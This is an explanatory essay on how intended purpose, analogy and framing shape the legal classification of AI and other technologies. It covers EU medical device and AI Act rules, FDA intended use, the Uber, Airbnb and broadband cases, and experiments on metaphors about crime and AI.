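# How analogies and framing shape which AI systems regulators treat as risky

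## How regulators decide which systems count as risky

Governments regulate AI systems mainly by sorting them into legal categories. The category determines how much testing a maker must do, whether anyone outside the company checks the results, and whether the maker must monitor the product after selling it. In the European Union and the United States, the sorting depends heavily on the maker's stated purpose for the product. Developers and regulators therefore often argue about what a new system resembles. For example, someone could compare a program that answers questions about symptoms with a medical textbook, a fitness tracker or a doctor. The comparison matters because a doctor needs a licence, while a textbook needs no regulator's permission.

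Such arguments have gone on in medical product law for decades. The EU's AI law follows the same product-safety pattern, so it helps to read the two together.

### Qualification and classification

Regulators first decide whether a body of rules covers a product (qualification). If it does, they decide which risk class the product belongs to (classification).

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), a product qualifies as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for one of several medical purposes, including diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Software can qualify, just as an instrument or an implant can. The device then falls into one of four classes, and the compliance guide *Intended purpose* points out that the same statement of purpose is the basis for both decisions. The manufacturer must show through a conformity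 assessment that the device meets the Regulation's requirements, and must keep collecting and analysing clinical data on its safety and performance. For the riskier classes, a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to test, inspect and certify, examines the evidence. None of these requirements apply to a product that does not qualify, so a manufacturer whose product is near the boundary usually gains much more by staying outside the rules than by dropping one class within them.

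In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which defines a device in its section 201(h). According to the law firm Mintz's *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In*, the definition covers products whose purpose is diagnosing or treating an illness or other condition, curing, easing or preventing one, or affecting the body's structure or the way it works. Some devices need FDA approval, clearance or another marketing authorisation before sale, and others are exempt. Congress has also written separate tests for some software that helps clinicians.

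The EU AI Act covers AI systems in every sector, so almost any AI product falls under it and the main dispute is over how to classify each one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes three risk levels. The Act bans systems that pose unacceptable risk. A high-risk system may be sold, but its provider (the company that markets it under its own name) must manage its risks, assess its conformity with the Act and monitor it after sale. For minimal-risk systems, the Act only encourages voluntary codes. Some systems also carry transparency duties. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) treats these as a separate level, but Gasiola and colleagues do not.

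A system can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. It can be a product such as a machine or medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law already requires an outside assessment of that product. Or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as helping judges interpret the law. Under amendments made in 2026, the duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products.

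### What counts as proof of purpose

All these rules depend on a product's intended purpose, which is the use its maker states for it. They differ in which sources a regulator may use to determine that purpose.

Article 2(12) of the Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose as "the use for which a device is intended" according to what the manufacturer says on the label, in the instructions, in sales and promotional material or statements, and in its clinical evaluation.

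Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose in nearly the same way. The purpose comes from the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation, and it includes "the specific context and conditions of use". The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) concludes from them that careless contracts or advertising could make a system high-risk by accident, which matters for general-purpose systems.

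American law calls the same idea "intended use" and defines it more broadly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), section 801.4 of title 21, equates it with the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. This is the intent a reasonable person would infer from the facts, even if the seller privately intended something else. Regulators can infer it from the seller's words, the article's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the seller distributes it.

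FDA gave examples when it issued the current text in the Federal Register (2021). A name like "CardioCalm" could be evidence of a purpose involving the heart. So could a stent's coating, if it is known to change how blood vessels calcify, even when the maker sells the stent for use outside blood vessels. In a 1992 case over surgeons' gloves, the manufacturer argued that it had not meant the gloves for medical procedures. The court held that they were devices because the sole customer, the US government, bought them only for medical use, and because the cornstarch on them was a type used only with medical gloves. Under the literal wording of the EU definition, the manufacturer would have had a stronger case, provided its documents did not mention surgery.

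Industry commenters wanted FDA to look only at promotional claims. FDA refused because a seller could then avoid regulation by omitting the claim or printing a false one. The Supreme Court has never settled whether FDA may look beyond those claims. In a 2000 tobacco case, the majority left the question open, while four dissenting justices sided with FDA. Other commenters objected that counting design as evidence would discourage products with several possible uses. FDA answered that it had done so for years without holding back development, and gave an example but no figures.

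### How a claim turns honey into a drug

A seller's claims can lead a court to treat a food as a drug, even when the product itself is unchanged. In a 1963 case that FDA cites in the Federal Register, a seller had presented honey as a panacea for various diseases, and a federal court in Michigan held that this claim established that the honey was intended for use as a drug. An appeals court affirmed the ruling in 1965.

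Sellers cannot always avoid drug regulation by labeling a product as something else. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana under labels such as "incense" and "not for human consumption", and the courts still treated it as a drug. The FDA explains that claims may matter most for a product like honey, which has no therapeutic effect of its own, but that a substance that acts on the body is not automatically exempt just because the seller makes no claims about it.

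Software falls between the two. It has no active ingredient for a laboratory to find, and it usually affects a patient through what somebody reads and then does, so the seller's claims probably matter more for software than for incense. Design can still matter. For example, the firm Mintz expects FDA to regulate a model that developers train specifically on medical texts so that it can interpret a patient's data or scans.

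### When the maker knows about other uses

Doctors may use an authorised device for something its label does not cover, and manufacturers often find out. Before 2021, the regulation required a manufacturer that knew of such a use to supply labeling for it. FDA proposed dropping that requirement in 2015, issued a different version in 2017 that rested on the "totality of the evidence", put it on hold after industry groups petitioned, and adopted the current text in 2021. FDA now does not treat a firm as intending a new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its device that way. The reasoning is that clinicians are entitled to use their judgement about individual patients, and FDA generally does not interfere with it.

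The protection applies only to devices that FDA has already authorised for some use or exempted from premarket notification, and only to their use by health care providers. FDA wrote in the Federal Register that its position does not extend to products that are not yet legally on the market as medical products. One commenter asked FDA to delete the word "solely" because it implies that knowledge can still count in combination with other evidence. FDA kept the word and confirmed that meaning.

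Mintz reads the rule more generously. Writing about chatbots in search engines, the firm concluded that FDA could not regulate one as a device merely because the company behind it knows people use it for medical advice; the company would have to promote or encourage that use. The rule's text doesn't quite support this. The exception doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot, which has no device authorisation and has many users who are not clinicians. The general rule therefore applies, and it allows, but does not require, a known use to be treated as evidence of intent. In the cases FDA cites, knowledge usually came with other incriminating facts, such as a seller offering balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, so Mintz could well be right about what FDA would do in practice.

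### Self-classification and foreseeable misuse

The maker of a product usually decides its legal category first, and an authority may check the decision later. This is called self-classification.

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system for a use on the Annex III list is high-risk by default, but its provider can take it out of that class by concluding that it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider may do so if it intends the system to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already finished, prepare an assessment, or spot departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human's judgement. The provider doesn't need anyone's approval, but it must document its assessment before sale, register the system, and hand over the documents if an authority asks. However, a system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating things like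 their health, reliability or performance at work, stays high-risk whatever its provider intends.

Gasiola and colleagues think this leaves room for what they call "risk hacking". Duties grow with the risk level, so providers have reason to seek a low classification, and the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk. A provider could therefore adjust a system's measurable features, or choose a favourable method, until the system falls below the threshold. The argument rests on an incentive that is hard to dispute, but there is little practice to test it against because the duties are still a year or more away.

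In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lawmakers explained that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. They worried that the older definition covered too much. Yet the amended Article 6 also treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, regardless of how the provider describes it and even if it serves only convenience or efficiency.

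Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use outside the intended purpose that the maker could have expected. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant and recruiters start ranking job applicants with it. Article 6 doesn't mention such misuse, so its being foreseeable does not in itself make the assistant high-risk. Providers only have to consider foreseeable misuse when managing the risks of a system that is already classed as high-risk. It is a little odd that this duty falls mostly on companies whose systems already had a risky stated purpose.

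A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by intending a system to produce such material. A provider also breaks it by marketing a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates the material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, even if the system's stated purpose is harmless.

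### Ability, design, claim and use

People who argue about these rules often fail to distinguish between what a system can do, what its developer built it to do, what its seller offers it for, and what people use it for. For example, a chatbot might run on a large language model, which is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions and carry out many other tasks. The chatbot can explain a blood test, but its developer designed it to handle written requests in general, the company sells it as a help with writing and study, and some customers ask it about their chest pain.

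A critic who complains that a chatbot gives medical advice and a developer who replies that it is not a medical product can both be right, because the critic means what the chatbot can do or how people use it, while the developer means what the maker says it is for. The EU definitions rest chiefly on the maker's stated purpose, along with its technical or clinical documents. FDA can also consider the product's design and, where the circumstances support it, its use. Ability alone seldom determines the category of a finished product, although European Parliament Research notes that the EU regulates general-purpose AI models, which underlie such chatbots, according to their capabilities.

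In one FDA example, a company submits medical software containing a function it has switched off. FDA explained in the Federal Register that it may not review that function at all, and the company must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. Until then, the product contains the function, but its legal category is unaffected.

### Analogy and framing

An analogy is an argument that a new case should be treated like a known one because they share relevant features. Framing is the choice of words and comparisons that emphasizes some features of a system over others. Calling a program's output a "diagnosis" instead of "information" draws attention to the patient rather than the reader who will judge the output.

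The European Union's Medical Device Regulation gives analogy a formal role. It covers a list of products with no medical purpose as well as medical devices, and the Commission may add a group of products to that list because they resemble a medical device in their characteristics and risks. Elsewhere, the comparison depends largely on a product's purpose, which gives wording its influence. A maker who states the purpose writes much of the evidence that the regulator will later weigh, and can choose comparisons that favour the lighter rules. The regulator then has to decide which known products the new one belongs with, starting from a description that already suggests an answer.

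## How analogies place a new system in an old category

When a developer compares a symptom-answering program with a medical textbook, the comparison is shorthand for an argument with five parts. Written out, it might run:

1. Known case: regulators do not treat a medical textbook as a medical device.
2. New case: a program answers written questions about symptoms.
3. Shared features: both give medical information in words, and neither touches the patient.
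4. Relevance claim: regulators leave textbooks alone because the reader has to judge the information and decide what to do with it.
5. Conclusion: regulators should leave the program alone too.

The relevance claim matters most. The program and the textbook share many legally irrelevant features, such as correct spelling, and only a reason for treating textbooks as we do can show which similarities matter. People also tend to leave this claim out. Someone who calls the program "a textbook you can talk to" names the two cases and leaves the listener to supply the rest of the argument.

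An opponent can deny that the program is like a textbook, because a textbook gives every reader the same page while the program responds to what a particular person typed. The opponent can also accept the likeness but deny that it matters. Perhaps regulators leave textbooks alone mainly because policing books would look like censorship. In that case, the reader's judgement has little to do with their decision, and the developer needs a different argument. Or the opponent can compare the program to something else, such as a doctor, who also gives medical information in words but needs a licence to do so.

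A rival comparison adds a second known case that the law treats the opposite way, but it doesn't by itself refute the first comparison. Someone still has to decide which of the shared features matter more, so both sides usually have to return to the relevance claim. Evidence about the product can settle whether two things are alike, but it can't show why the law treats the known case as it does. A court can therefore have all the facts and still face a hard choice of category.

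### Uber and Airbnb

In October 2014 Elite Taxi, an association of taxi drivers in Barcelona, sued Uber's Spanish company for unfair competition. Neither the company nor its non-professional drivers held the licences that local taxi rules required. According to the labour-law researcher Ilda Durri, Uber replied that its app was only a technical platform and therefore an "information society service", which in EU law means a service that people normally pay for and receive at a distance, electronically and on request. EU countries can restrict such services from other member states only on certain grounds and after certain steps. The Spanish court thought the unfair competition claim would fail if Uber was right, and asked the EU's highest court which category applied.

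In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union concluded that Uber's app was an integral part of a larger service whose main component was transport. The judges accepted that connecting a driver with a passenger is, in principle, a separate service from driving, and that a booking app meets the definition of an information society service. But they held that Uber did more than connect people. Without the app, these drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have used them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over the terms. It set at least the maximum fare, took the passenger's money before paying the driver a share, and could exclude drivers whose cars or conduct did not meet its standards.

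The Court accepted that Uber resembles an online booking service, but denied that this likeness settled the matter and preferred a different known case, the taxi. The judges never wrote that Uber resembles a taxi company, since they were applying definitions. But they used taxis as their example of a transport service, and their points about control and dependence served as the relevance claim described above.

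Airbnb faced a similar challenge in France, where a tourism trade association complained that the company was acting as an estate agent without the licence that French law requires. This time the platform won. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its reasons in the press release *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (2019), and the law firm Taylor Wessing gives more detail in *traveltech and the country or origin principle*.

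| | Uber | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the platform | These drivers and passengers would not have done business without it | Hosts and guests have other channels, such as estate agents and classified adverts |
| Price | Uber sets at least the maximum fare | Nothing in the file showed that Airbnb sets or caps rents |
| Control over suppliers | Uber selects drivers and can exclude them | Airbnb has no decisive influence over the selection of hosts or accommodation |
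| Category | Transport service | Information society service |
| Consequence | Each EU country sets the conditions | France could not enforce its licence rule against Airbnb, because it had not notified the European Commission |

Airbnb also offered hosts insurance, photography, payment handling and a tool for estimating the rent. The Court treated all of these as extras that did not change the main service.

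The difference over price looks solid, but the difference over dependence is less so, because it varies with how narrowly one describes the service. Passengers in Barcelona had other ways to get across town, just as guests in Paris had other ways to find a room. The Court asked whether these particular amateur drivers would have carried anyone without Uber, but whether accommodation in general depended on Airbnb. If it had asked about people who would never have let their spare room without the website, the two companies might have looked more alike.

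The Court's reasons also don't really answer the association's comparison. They show that Airbnb is separate from the business of providing accommodation, but so is an estate agent. Airbnb could therefore be like an estate agent and still be an information society service. France lost because it skipped a procedural step. EU countries may restrict such a service, for example to protect consumers, if they first ask its home country to act and notify the Commission, and France had not notified the Commission.

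### Broadband as a car or as a pizza delivery

In the United States, a dispute over broadband lasted more than two decades because courts kept letting the regulator change what it compared broadband to. The Communications Act distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. A telecommunications service carries information the user chooses, unchanged, between points the user chooses. Its provider is a "common carrier", which must charge reasonable and non-discriminatory rates and let other carriers connect to its network. An information service lets users do things like store, process or retrieve information via telecommunications, and its provider does not have those duties.

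Both categories grew out of older comparisons. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, traced the history in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). The Act drew on the regulation of railroads and public utilities. Congress added the two categories in 1996, following a distinction the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) drew in 1980 between basic service, like the telephone, and computer processing offered over telephone lines.

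In 2002 the FCC decided that internet access over cable was an information service only, so cable companies did not have to open their lines to competing internet providers. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in 2005 as *Brand X*. The FCC agreed that a cable company uses telecommunications to supply internet access. The justices had to decide whether the company also "offers" telecommunications to its customers.

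According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared* (2005), six justices sided with the FCC and compared broadband with a car, whose components work together as one product. They contrasted this with functionally separate things, such as pets and leashes. They argued that the comparison fit because a company offers what the consumer perceives as the finished product, and a cable customer uses the line only together with the information processing that internet access involves.

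Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the three dissenters, thought broadband was more like pizza delivery. A pizzeria that delivers is offering delivery, even if nobody can order the delivery alone. He called it "ridiculous" to deny that a company offers one part of a package merely because it doesn't sell that part separately. He had some evidence for the comparison, since the FCC required separate sale of the transmission path for dial-up and for DSL, which is broadband over telephone lines. A reasonable customer could therefore see transmission and internet service as separate parts of a cable subscription too.

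Both sides therefore judged the service from the customer's point of view, but they disagreed about what the customer sees. The car and pizza analogies do little to settle that disagreement, because each is a clear example of one of the two possible answers. Anyone who finds the cable line more like an engine than a delivery driver has already chosen between those answers.

The majority did not hold that the car was the best comparison. Under a doctrine called *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they would have read it differently, so the FCC was free to choose the comparison and later to choose again. It did so repeatedly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025). The FCC made broadband a telecommunications service in 2015 so that it could impose net neutrality rules, which stop providers from blocking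 or discriminating against lawful content. It reversed that decision in late 2017 and restored it in 2024. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld both the 2015 decision and the 2017 reversal. Still, the law was more stable than these changes may suggest. A judge at an earlier stage of the Sixth Circuit case counted only three years out of twenty-eight in which broadband had not been an information service.

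In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, and in January 2025 the Sixth Circuit decided, without deferring to the FCC, that broadband is an information service. It held that *Brand X* did not bind it, because that decision upheld the FCC's 2002 order and this case concerned its 2024 order. The FCC had argued that customers see their provider as a "dumb pipe", a conduit to other companies' content. The court replied that a provider offers the capability to retrieve content even when someone else stores it.

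The FCC objected that, by the court's reasoning, a telephone company would also provide an information service because it gives access to other people's information, and nobody believes that it does. The judges rejected the comparison. They wrote that a telephone line transmits what a speaker creates during the call, while an internet user retrieves data already stored on a computer. This distinction fits a conversation between friends, but it is weaker for a call to a recorded weather forecast, because the recording exists before the call.

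The Congressional Research Service expects new orders from other agencies to face the same kind of challenge, even when they rely on readings that courts once accepted as reasonable. FDA is presumably one of those agencies. If FDA groups a program with medical devices, a court will now ask whether that is the best reading of the statute, so FDA's comparison carries less weight than it would have in 2005.

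### Whether an analogy adds anything

Legal theorists disagree about how much analogies contribute to legal reasoning. Cass Sunstein defends analogy as a way for people to agree about a case without agreeing about theory. One judge might care about passengers' safety and another about fairness to licensed taxi drivers, and both could sign the Uber judgment without settling which concern justifies taxi licences. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Matthijs Maas uses the idea in *AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors from the Institute for Law & AI, and adds a practical reason to use analogies. Extending an existing rule by analogy saves officials from renegotiating a hard-won legislative deal. This is especially attractive in international law, where amending a treaty can be slow and painful.

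Larry Alexander holds that analogy adds nothing to the underlying principle. He argues that people need a principle to tell which similarities matter, and once they have it, they can apply it directly to the new case. On this view, the principle and the facts about the new product are enough to reach the conclusion, and the known case is only an illustration.

*Brand X* fits Alexander's view well. The justices had vivid comparisons on both sides but still split six to three, because the comparisons could not settle what "offer" means. The European cases are more mixed. By the time of Airbnb the Court had a rule, which was to ask whether the platform forms an integral part of some larger service. That seems to fit Alexander's view too, but the Court had developed the rule in Uber and went back to that case to explain why Airbnb was different. It also did not explain why control over prices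 should affect whether a city can demand a licence. Sunstein could call that sensible, since the judges didn't need a theory of licensing to decide the case, but it leaves the next company to guess how much control is too much.

Alexander is probably right that a comparison proves nothing without a claim about which similarities matter, and that with such a claim it could be restated as a rule. Sunstein seems closer to how officials work in practice, since people are often surer that a taxi firm needs a licence than of any general explanation of why.

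### Fifty-five comparisons for AI

Maas's review describes how metaphors affect five stages of policy. First, they affect what people invent. By one account, the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers committed to electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. Second, they affect who studies a technology, as when the comparison between software code and legal text attracted lawyers. Third, they help determine which issues get onto the regulatory agenda. Fourth, they affect how policymakers frame the problem. Early debates about nanotechnology, for example, relied heavily on comparisons to asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Fifth, they affect how legislators and courts apply the law.

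Most of this evidence comes from case histories, and it is hard to tell from a case history whether different words would have led to a different policy. Experiments on readers can isolate the effect of a metaphor, but they address a smaller question. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), by Claire Boine, illustrates this difficulty. After Google's AlphaGo beat the world's best players at Go, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment", and American writers and officials began to describe AI as a new Cold War. Boine argues that this made export controls feel natural and cooperation on safety seem naive. Her argument is plausible, but by her own account the United States also depended on chips from a single company in Taiwan, which would have worried officials whatever metaphor they used.

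The Institute for Law & AI review lists 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five groups:

- what AI is, such as a black box or a brain
- how it works, such as an agent or a pattern-matcher
- how people relate to it, such as a tool or an animal
- how people use it, such as an adviser or a weapon
- its unintended effects, such as pollution of the information people rely on

The number of entries in Maas's list means little, and he presents the list as a starting point. In *Narrative Frames*, Daniel Stone (2026) sorted 685 metaphors from a general database, compared the result with 82 earlier studies, and arrived at 49 frames. He complains that researchers often build a new typology for each study, which makes their results hard to compare.

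Some analogies for AI have conflicting policy implications. Someone who thinks of AI as a field of science will want researchers to publish freely, while someone who thinks of it as a weapon will worry about proliferation and want to know who has it. Calling an AI system a product suggests safety testing and procurement rules, while calling it an adviser raises questions that safety tests can miss, such as confidentiality and whether it must act in the user's interest. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts "black box", which implies that AI is beyond understanding, with "organism", which implies that scientists can study it. These two seem to conflict less, since biologists study many organisms they don't fully understand.

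In American law, a chatbot maker's liability could depend on whether the chatbot resembles a search engine. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that their users post. If courts treat a chatbot like a search engine, its maker may get some of that protection. If they decide that the chatbot creates its answers, the maker becomes an "information content provider" and is liable for what the chatbot writes. In 2023, the Supreme Court decided two cases that could have clarified how far Section 230 reaches, but it didn't address the issue in either.

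Some metaphors can be wrong, although Maas holds that a metaphor can only be more or less suitable for some purpose. In copyright lawsuits over AI image generators, the plaintiffs called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training images. Critics answered that the programs store no such copies, and that a better comparison is an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Whether a model contains copies of its training images is a question of fact, and if it doesn't, the collage comparison is wrong regardless of its purpose.

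### What an early category leaves out

Gregory Mandel, who studies how law responds to new technology, warns that the categories first applied to a new technology often miss what is new about it. His explanation, quoted in the Institute for Law & AI review, is partly psychological. People reach for examples that come easily to mind, judge a new thing by its resemblance to a familiar type, and feel more comfortable with the law they already have.

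Broadband is a mild example. In 1998 the FCC classed DSL as a telecommunications service, and by the Sixth Circuit's account nobody in the industry found this odd. At the time, telephone companies sold the fast line and other companies usually sold the internet access. Within a few years cable companies were selling both together, so it was no longer obvious whether broadband was like a telephone line, even though the FCC had described the technology correctly.

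Lawmakers can't escape the problem by writing a technical definition instead of using an analogy. Maas gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, whose drafters did not anticipate a later Soviet system that could position nuclear weapons in space without, strictly speaking, putting them "in orbit". American export controls of the 1990s similarly set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as if computers would not get much faster. In each case the drafters used a technical feature as a proxy for the danger they had in mind, and the feature later no longer matched the danger.

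In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) think policymakers have already fallen into an "analogy trap" with AI, treating it as a product, a platform or infrastructure and ending up with rules that overlap and contradict each other. They argue that the EU AI Act treats AI as all three at once. Boine similarly argues that the Act's makers combined incompatible ideas of what AI is under one unstable label.

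Some overlap between categories is harmless, because two rules contradict each other only when they demand incompatible things from the same company. American authorities treat Bitcoin as property for tax purposes and as a commodity for market regulation. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors cite this as a sign of confusion, but the two laws have different aims, and a feature that matters for collecting tax may not matter for policing a market. The same could be true of a chatbot that one law treats as a product and another as a publisher.

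Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that reasoning by analogy is a normal and often successful way for institutions to learn. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They stress that this is a claim about what the systems do and implies nothing about personhood. The proposal is still an analogy to states and enterprises, based on their shared power over consequential decisions. A critic can reply that states and enterprises answer for their decisions through people whom a court can summon.

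## What experiments show about the effect of framing

Experiments on framing are easier to interpret when three meanings of the word are kept separate. A speaker can change the wording but not the facts. A speaker can also change the information, for example by adding that a program missed several heart attacks. Finally, a maker can change a product's stated purpose, which the law treats as evidence. That may move the product into another legal category even if nobody's opinion of it changes.

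### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on wording are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" it, with the same crime figures in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version a student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (such as more police or prisons) and social reform (such as better schools). Four online experiments varied the set-up.

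| How the two groups met the metaphor | Answers counted | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| In two sentences of the report | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| As one word in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| As a word in a synonym task before the report | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| As one word in the first sentence, before choosing a topic to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| As one word in the last sentence, before choosing a topic to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

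Merely thinking about beasts or viruses beforehand made no difference, and neither did a metaphor that came after the facts. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor gives readers a structure into which they fit what they read next. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most named the statistics. The same researchers reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) that metaphors affected even people who couldn't remember them.

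Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted that one word alone had caused the original result. The rest of the crime report also contained metaphors, such as weakened "defense systems", that could fit either a beast or a virus. The original experiments had no neutral version, so Steen and colleagues added one that called crime a "problem", and tested every version with and without the supporting metaphors. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments. The first three had about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, so the fourth had 1,026. In the fourth, 53% of those who read "beast" ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem".

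Two of these experiments also recorded people's preferences before they read the report. Their preferences shifted towards enforcement after they read it, whichever version they got. On a scale from 0 to 2, the American average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues attribute this to the information about crime. That is plausible, but the earlier question was about the country's ten largest cities and the later one was about Addison, so the change of question could explain part of the shift.

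Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five answer options had changed in meaning. In an earlier survey, 35 people had rated neighbourhood watch schemes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform. In 2014, a new sample of 242 rated them as closer to reform. With that option recoded, readers of "beast" were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, both in the comparable part of Steen's largest experiment and in a new one with 526 people. Under the old coding, the difference in the combined data was in the opposite direction. The new ratings support the recoding, but the result is fragile because its direction depends on how one answer option is coded.

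Their second new experiment avoided the problem by offering only two choices, street patrols or school reform. Among the 521 participants, 61.0% of those who read "beast" chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". The researchers had reported in 2011 that metaphors could matter more than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. In this experiment, the parties differed by about 22 points, nearly three times the gap between the metaphor groups.

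A German replication gives only weak support. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and found the expected difference only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. They also used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction (p = 0.034). When they included the mixed answers, as the original study had, the difference was not statistically significant.

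A single metaphor probably does influence some readers, but an effect of five to eight points seems more likely than the original eighteen.

### Human-like language about AI

Critics of AI coverage worry that words such as "think" and "hallucination" lead readers to misjudge what AI systems are. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Four groups read seven or eight pages of edited articles about large language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer language. For example, in a sentence about how nobody fully understands the models, the human-like version had the phrase "think and make the decisions they do", and the plainer version had "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss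 of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no difference on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five, and there was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers.

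A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of AI's dangers, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if their view had changed than if it had not. They also had less confidence in safety testing, for which the same ratio was about 37. Their views on replacing workers and on the responsibility of users and developers changed little or not at all.

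The result on society is convincing because people answered the same question twice. The result on safety testing is less convincing because the two surveys asked different questions about testing, and Hou and colleagues measured this group's change without a comparison group. The warning articles also differed from the others in facts and arguments, not only in tone, so the results don't show the effect of alarming words alone.

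Surveys can make metaphors look more powerful than these experiments suggest. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and analysed 11,790 answers. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less. But people who already distrust AI are likely to choose unflattering metaphors, so the survey can't show that hearing those metaphors would make others distrust AI.

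Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which human-like or trust-related language did not affect judgements of AI products overall. One tested calling a car's AI "trustworthy" or "reliable". A product's name may have more influence when it seems to describe what the product can do. For example, a driver who knows nothing else about "Autopilot", a name that has led to legal disputes, might take the name as information about how closely to watch the road.

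### Experiments that change the information

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes its experiment as one on framing, but the texts contained different facts. The researchers assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI saving energy, read about AI using as much energy as whole nations, or read nothing. Whether a text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

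On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read nothing gave AI's effect on the environment an average score of 8.5. The positive text raised the score by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It rose by 5.4 points after the negative text and fell by 4.2 after the positive one. The abstract reports the fall as a finding, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15.4 points after the positive text, perhaps because the text was about saving energy in buildings.

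New information can therefore change people's beliefs about AI much more than their views on regulation. Someone who comes to accept that AI uses a lot of electricity may still think existing rules are enough, or may already have wanted stricter ones.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a research note from 2021, describes an experiment in a nationally representative survey. People who read a "social progress" frame supported AI more than those who read a "Pandora's box" frame. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs had no effect on their own, though they changed the effect of the text. The "Pandora's box" metaphor also implies a prediction that people will release something they can't put back, so a reader who becomes more cautious may be responding to that prediction rather than to the metaphor itself.

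Even a definition of AI can change what people think they are judging. In a pilot survey for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people read one of five short definitions of AI as a way of finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data. Their understanding of AI improved on average, and 21% said their understanding had changed. However, everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice.

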